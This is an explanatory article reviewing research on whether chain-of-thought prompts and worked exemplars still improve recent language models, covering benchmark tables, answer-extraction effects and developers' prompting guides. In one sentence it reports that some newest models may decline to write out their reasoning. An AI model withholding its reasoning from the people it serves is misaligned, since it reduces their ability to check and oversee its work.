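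| Prompt | Mathstral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem only | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| 8 exemplars from GSM8K | 73.0 | 86.4 | 79.8 |
| 8 solutions by the model itself | 83.3 | 89.4 | 75.8 |
| 8 solutions by the model itself, written after "Let's think step by step" | 85.5 | 91.5 | 82.0 |

In 2022, prompting with the question alone gave by far the lowest scores on GSM8K. In the newer tests, it scored higher than prompting with eight human-written exemplars on two of the three models, and adding the trigger sentence raised the score by only 2.3 points on those two.

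Llama still needed some guidance. In one problem, someone has 10 liters of orange drink that is two-thirds water, spills one liter, and adds the rest to 15 liters of pineapple drink that is three-fifths water. The remaining 9 liters of orange drink contain 6 liters of water and the pineapple drink contains 9, so the correct answer is 15 liters of water. Given only the problem, Mathstral worked through these steps and answered 15. Llama first wrote 16, then reached 15 in its explanation, but returned to 16 at the end. Llama's steps came after its first answer, as they did in Wei's test with the chain of thought last, and did not help.

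Mathstral lost almost 11 points with exemplars from GSM8K but hardly any with its own solutions, which suggests that the style of the human-written solutions caused most of the drop. Pushkin and colleagues describe a trade-off between guidance and distraction, in which exemplars show the model how to reason but the model must also adapt to an unfamiliar style and format. GSM8K's solutions are fairly brief, so a model that copies them may also show less working than it normally would, although the team did not test this. In either case, the exemplars must have affected Mathstral's answers.

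The case is much weaker for Qwen. According to the paper's text, Qwen scored at most 83.4% with exemplars from the dataset, 5 points below its score with the problem alone. But the paper's table includes a score of 87.6% with four exemplars, 1 point below the score with the problem alone. The 83.4% maximum matches only the scores from prompts with extra formatting instructions and a fixed extraction rule.

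Differences in test setup can affect scores as much as exemplars do. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B solved about 86% of GSM8K both with and without exemplars. In Pushkin's tests, it solved about 80% with exemplars and 81% with the trigger sentence.

### How a model can score 3%

Pushkin's team extracted each answer in two ways. A fixed rule looked for the format used in GSM8K's solutions, four hash signs followed by a number. Alternatively, a follow-up prompt asked the model to state only its final answer. Both methods used the same solutions, so any difference between the scores comes from the extraction. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

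| Exemplars from GSM8K | Accuracy, fixed rule (%) | Invalid answers, fixed rule (%) | Accuracy, follow-up prompt (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.0 | 96.5 | 86.9 |
| 2 | 14.7 | 82.4 | 85.8 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 39.9 | 87.6 |
| 8 | 72.9 | 16.1 | 86.4 |
| 16 | 81.1 | 4.6 | 84.5 |

Qwen solved most of the problems with one exemplar and did slightly worse with 16. Its score under the fixed rule was very low with one exemplar and rose with the next fifteen because it learned to write the hash signs, not because its arithmetic improved. A single exemplar was enough when the prompt also described the format, which raised the fixed-rule score to 83.3%.

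### Difficult questions, asked 25 times

Strong models have little room to improve on grade-school mathematics. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) instead used the harder science questions of GPQA Diamond. They compared "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly, without explanation, and asked every question 25 times under each condition.

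Among ordinary models, average accuracy improved most for Gemini 2.0 Flash (13.5%) and Claude Sonnet 3.5 (11.7%). The smallest gain, 4.4% for GPT-4o-mini, was not statistically significant. Among reasoning models, o3-mini gained 2.9% and o4-mini 3.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3%.

The team also measured consistency by counting the questions a model answered correctly on all 25 attempts. By this measure, Sonnet 3.5 improved by 10.1%, but Gemini 1.5 Pro fell by 17.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 13.1%. Rare mistakes have a large effect on this measure, since a model that is right 98% of the time on a question has only about a 60% chance of getting it right 25 times in a row. A chain of thought can help with hard questions but introduce occasional mistakes on easy ones.

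With the instruction, ordinary models also took 35% to 600% longer than when answering directly (about 5 to 15 extra seconds), and reasoning models took 20% to 80% longer (10 to 20 extra seconds).

The comparison with direct answers overstates how useful the "step by step" instruction usually is. Many of the ordinary models write some reasoning by default, and the instruction to answer without explanation stops them, so part of the gain comes from the harm done by forbidding steps. Compared with a prompt that gave neither instruction, asking for steps had little effect on models that already wrote them.

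### Tasks where steps lower accuracy

*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2025) drew on psychology to find tasks on which people do worse when they put their thinking into words. On three kinds of these tasks, models also did worse with a chain of thought. On one of the three, the reasoning model o1-preview scored 36.3% lower than GPT-4o did without a chain of thought, though the reasoning may not account for the whole gap because the two models differ in other ways.

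A similar problem affects *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, in which Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) showed models short records of games and asked them to work out the hidden rules. In their version of chess, some pieces moved in ordinary ways and others followed invented rules, such as moving any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Most models identified more than 90% of the ordinary rules. On one invented chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55% to 65% of the time, while the corresponding reasoning models scored below 25%.

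The team found the same pattern in poker, dice games and blackjack. But they compared four ordinary models with four reasoning models, not the same model with and without steps. Two of the reasoning models had only 32 billion parameters, including the version of DeepSeek-R1 that they compared with the far larger DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, also judged whether each proposed rule was correct.

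Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They treat a chain as a series of corrections to a guess, in which the error after step k is

eₖ = (1 − γₖαₖ)eₖ₋₁ − γₖεₖ.

Here αₖ measures how well the question asked at step k targets the remaining error. It is 1 for a perfect question, 0 for an irrelevant one and negative for a misleading one. The weight γₖ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the model moves in response to the new evidence, and εₖ is random noise in that evidence. With α = 1 and γ = 0.5, for example, every step halves the old error but adds some noise.

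According to their theorem, the expected squared error first falls and then rises as the chain gets longer, so there is a best length. The equation doesn't produce this pattern if every step is equally good. With α = 1, γ = 0.5, independent noise of variance 1 and an initial squared error of 4, the expected squared error is 1.25, 0.56 and 0.39 after one, two and three steps, and it keeps falling toward 0.33. A chain can help at first and harm later only if its later steps are worse than its earlier ones, for instance because the questions drift away from the problem.

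*The Curse of CoT* (2025) reports that chain-of-thought prompting worsened performance on some tasks that require a model to learn from examples in the prompt. Reasoning models generated 40 times as many tokens as ordinary models that answered directly, but did no better and sometimes did worse.

The most tightly controlled evidence comes from code generation. In *Think Less, Code Better*, Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026) put "Think step by step" in a comment before 164 Python problems. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder at three sizes, before and after instruction tuning. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, first without the comment and then with it.

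| Version | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before instruction tuning | 9.8 → 23.2 | 17.7 → 34.1 | 15.9 → 44.5 |
| After instruction tuning | 64.6 → 49.4 | 84.1 → 83.5 | 84.1 → 86.6 |

The sentence helped every untuned version, and the benefit grew with model size. After tuning, it lowered the smallest version's score by 15.2 points and had no statistically significant effect on the two larger ones. It also had no significant effect on DeepSeek-Coder, a small model from another family, before or after tuning.

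Truncation explains only a small part of the small tuned model's loss in accuracy, though Ghoshal's team suspected that the model was reaching its output limit. With the comment, its average output grew from 227 to 339 tokens, and the share cut off at the 512-token limit rose from 1.2% to 9.1%. Every truncated program failed. But accuracy also fell by about 14 points among the programs that did fit, so the extra explanation seems to have made the code itself worse.

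Chain-of-thought prompting can also hurt performance beyond small models and unusual games. Ghoshal and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which 86.3% of the models tested did worse on clinical text with chains of thought.

### What developers advise

OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide for models such as o3 and o4-mini, recommends against chain-of-thought prompts. These models already reason internally, so asking them to think step by step is unnecessary and can reduce performance. The guide suggests trying a prompt without examples first and adding a few only if the output has more complex requirements. The examples should match the instructions closely, because discrepancies can lead to poor results.

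For its later model GPT-5.5, OpenAI advises users to start with the smallest prompt that does the job, then adjust the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same setting, so users of either model who want more steps can change the setting instead of rewording the prompt.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.1, favors general instructions because a request to "think thoroughly" often leads to better reasoning than a step-by-step plan written by a person. Asking for a chain of thought in the prompt is a fallback for when the model's built-in thinking is off. On several of the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5, users should rely on the built-in thinking instead, because these models may decline to write out their reasoning.

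Anthropic is more positive about examples than OpenAI. Its guide describes them as one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure, which agrees with what Cheng's team found. But it also says that worked examples influence how Claude approaches similar problems in its own thinking, and recommends showing the problem, the method and the expected answer. If so, examples can still convey a method to a reasoning model. The developers' guides give no measurements for these recommendations, so they are better evidence of current practice than of effect size.

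The steps still matter despite this advice, but developers now have the model produce them without relying on the prompt. Anthropic explains that thinking improves results on complex tasks because the model can try approaches, check intermediate results and drop those that fail. Users pay for the thinking tokens even when they can't see them.

### What training now supplies

Cheng's and Pushkin's teams both attribute the change to training. Recent models have learned from large amounts of text with worked solutions, so they no longer need a prompt to show them how to write out steps. Cheng and colleagues compare this to people, who rely on worked examples as beginners and much less once they know a subject.

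Neither team tested this directly, but several results support it. Exemplars still help older models that had less of this training. Flan-PaLM, already trained on chains of thought, did equally well with relevant and irrelevant exemplars. The closest comparison is Qwen2.5-Coder, whose tuned and untuned versions have the same architecture and size. The trigger sentence at least roughly doubled the untuned version's score but never significantly helped the tuned one. The comparison is imperfect because the tuned versions received the question in a chat format and the untuned ones received it as plain text.

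Training may also have made these benchmarks a poor test of worked examples. If a developer trains a model on GSM8K's thousands of public solutions, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, repeating eight of them in the prompt adds little. Worked examples might be more useful for a task that is rare in the training data.

### Problems longer than the exemplars

Most of these studies don't examine easy-to-hard generalization. Pushkin's exemplars came from the same collection as the test problems, so the two were similar in length and difficulty. Cheng's team also used a harder benchmark, but chose its exemplars from that benchmark's training problems. Meincke's team used no exemplars. Sprague and colleagues tested almost no long planning tasks.

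In earlier research, worked examples mattered most when the problem was long and the procedure unfamiliar, as when Codex added long numbers or GPT-4 planned how to stack blocks. An average score on GSM8K can't show whether a recent model would still benefit in such cases. The planning tests on reasoning models vary the puzzle size but mostly keep the prompt the same.

To test directly whether recent models need exemplars, researchers could invent a procedure that no model has seen, write exemplars with two, five and ten steps, and test each set on problems of 10 to 1,000 steps. They would also need a prompt that states the rules without any exemplars, because a model can't be expected to guess an invented procedure. If the exemplars made no difference at any length, that would be much stronger evidence that recent models don't need them. If they helped only on the longest problems, the standard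 benchmarks would not have shown the benefit.
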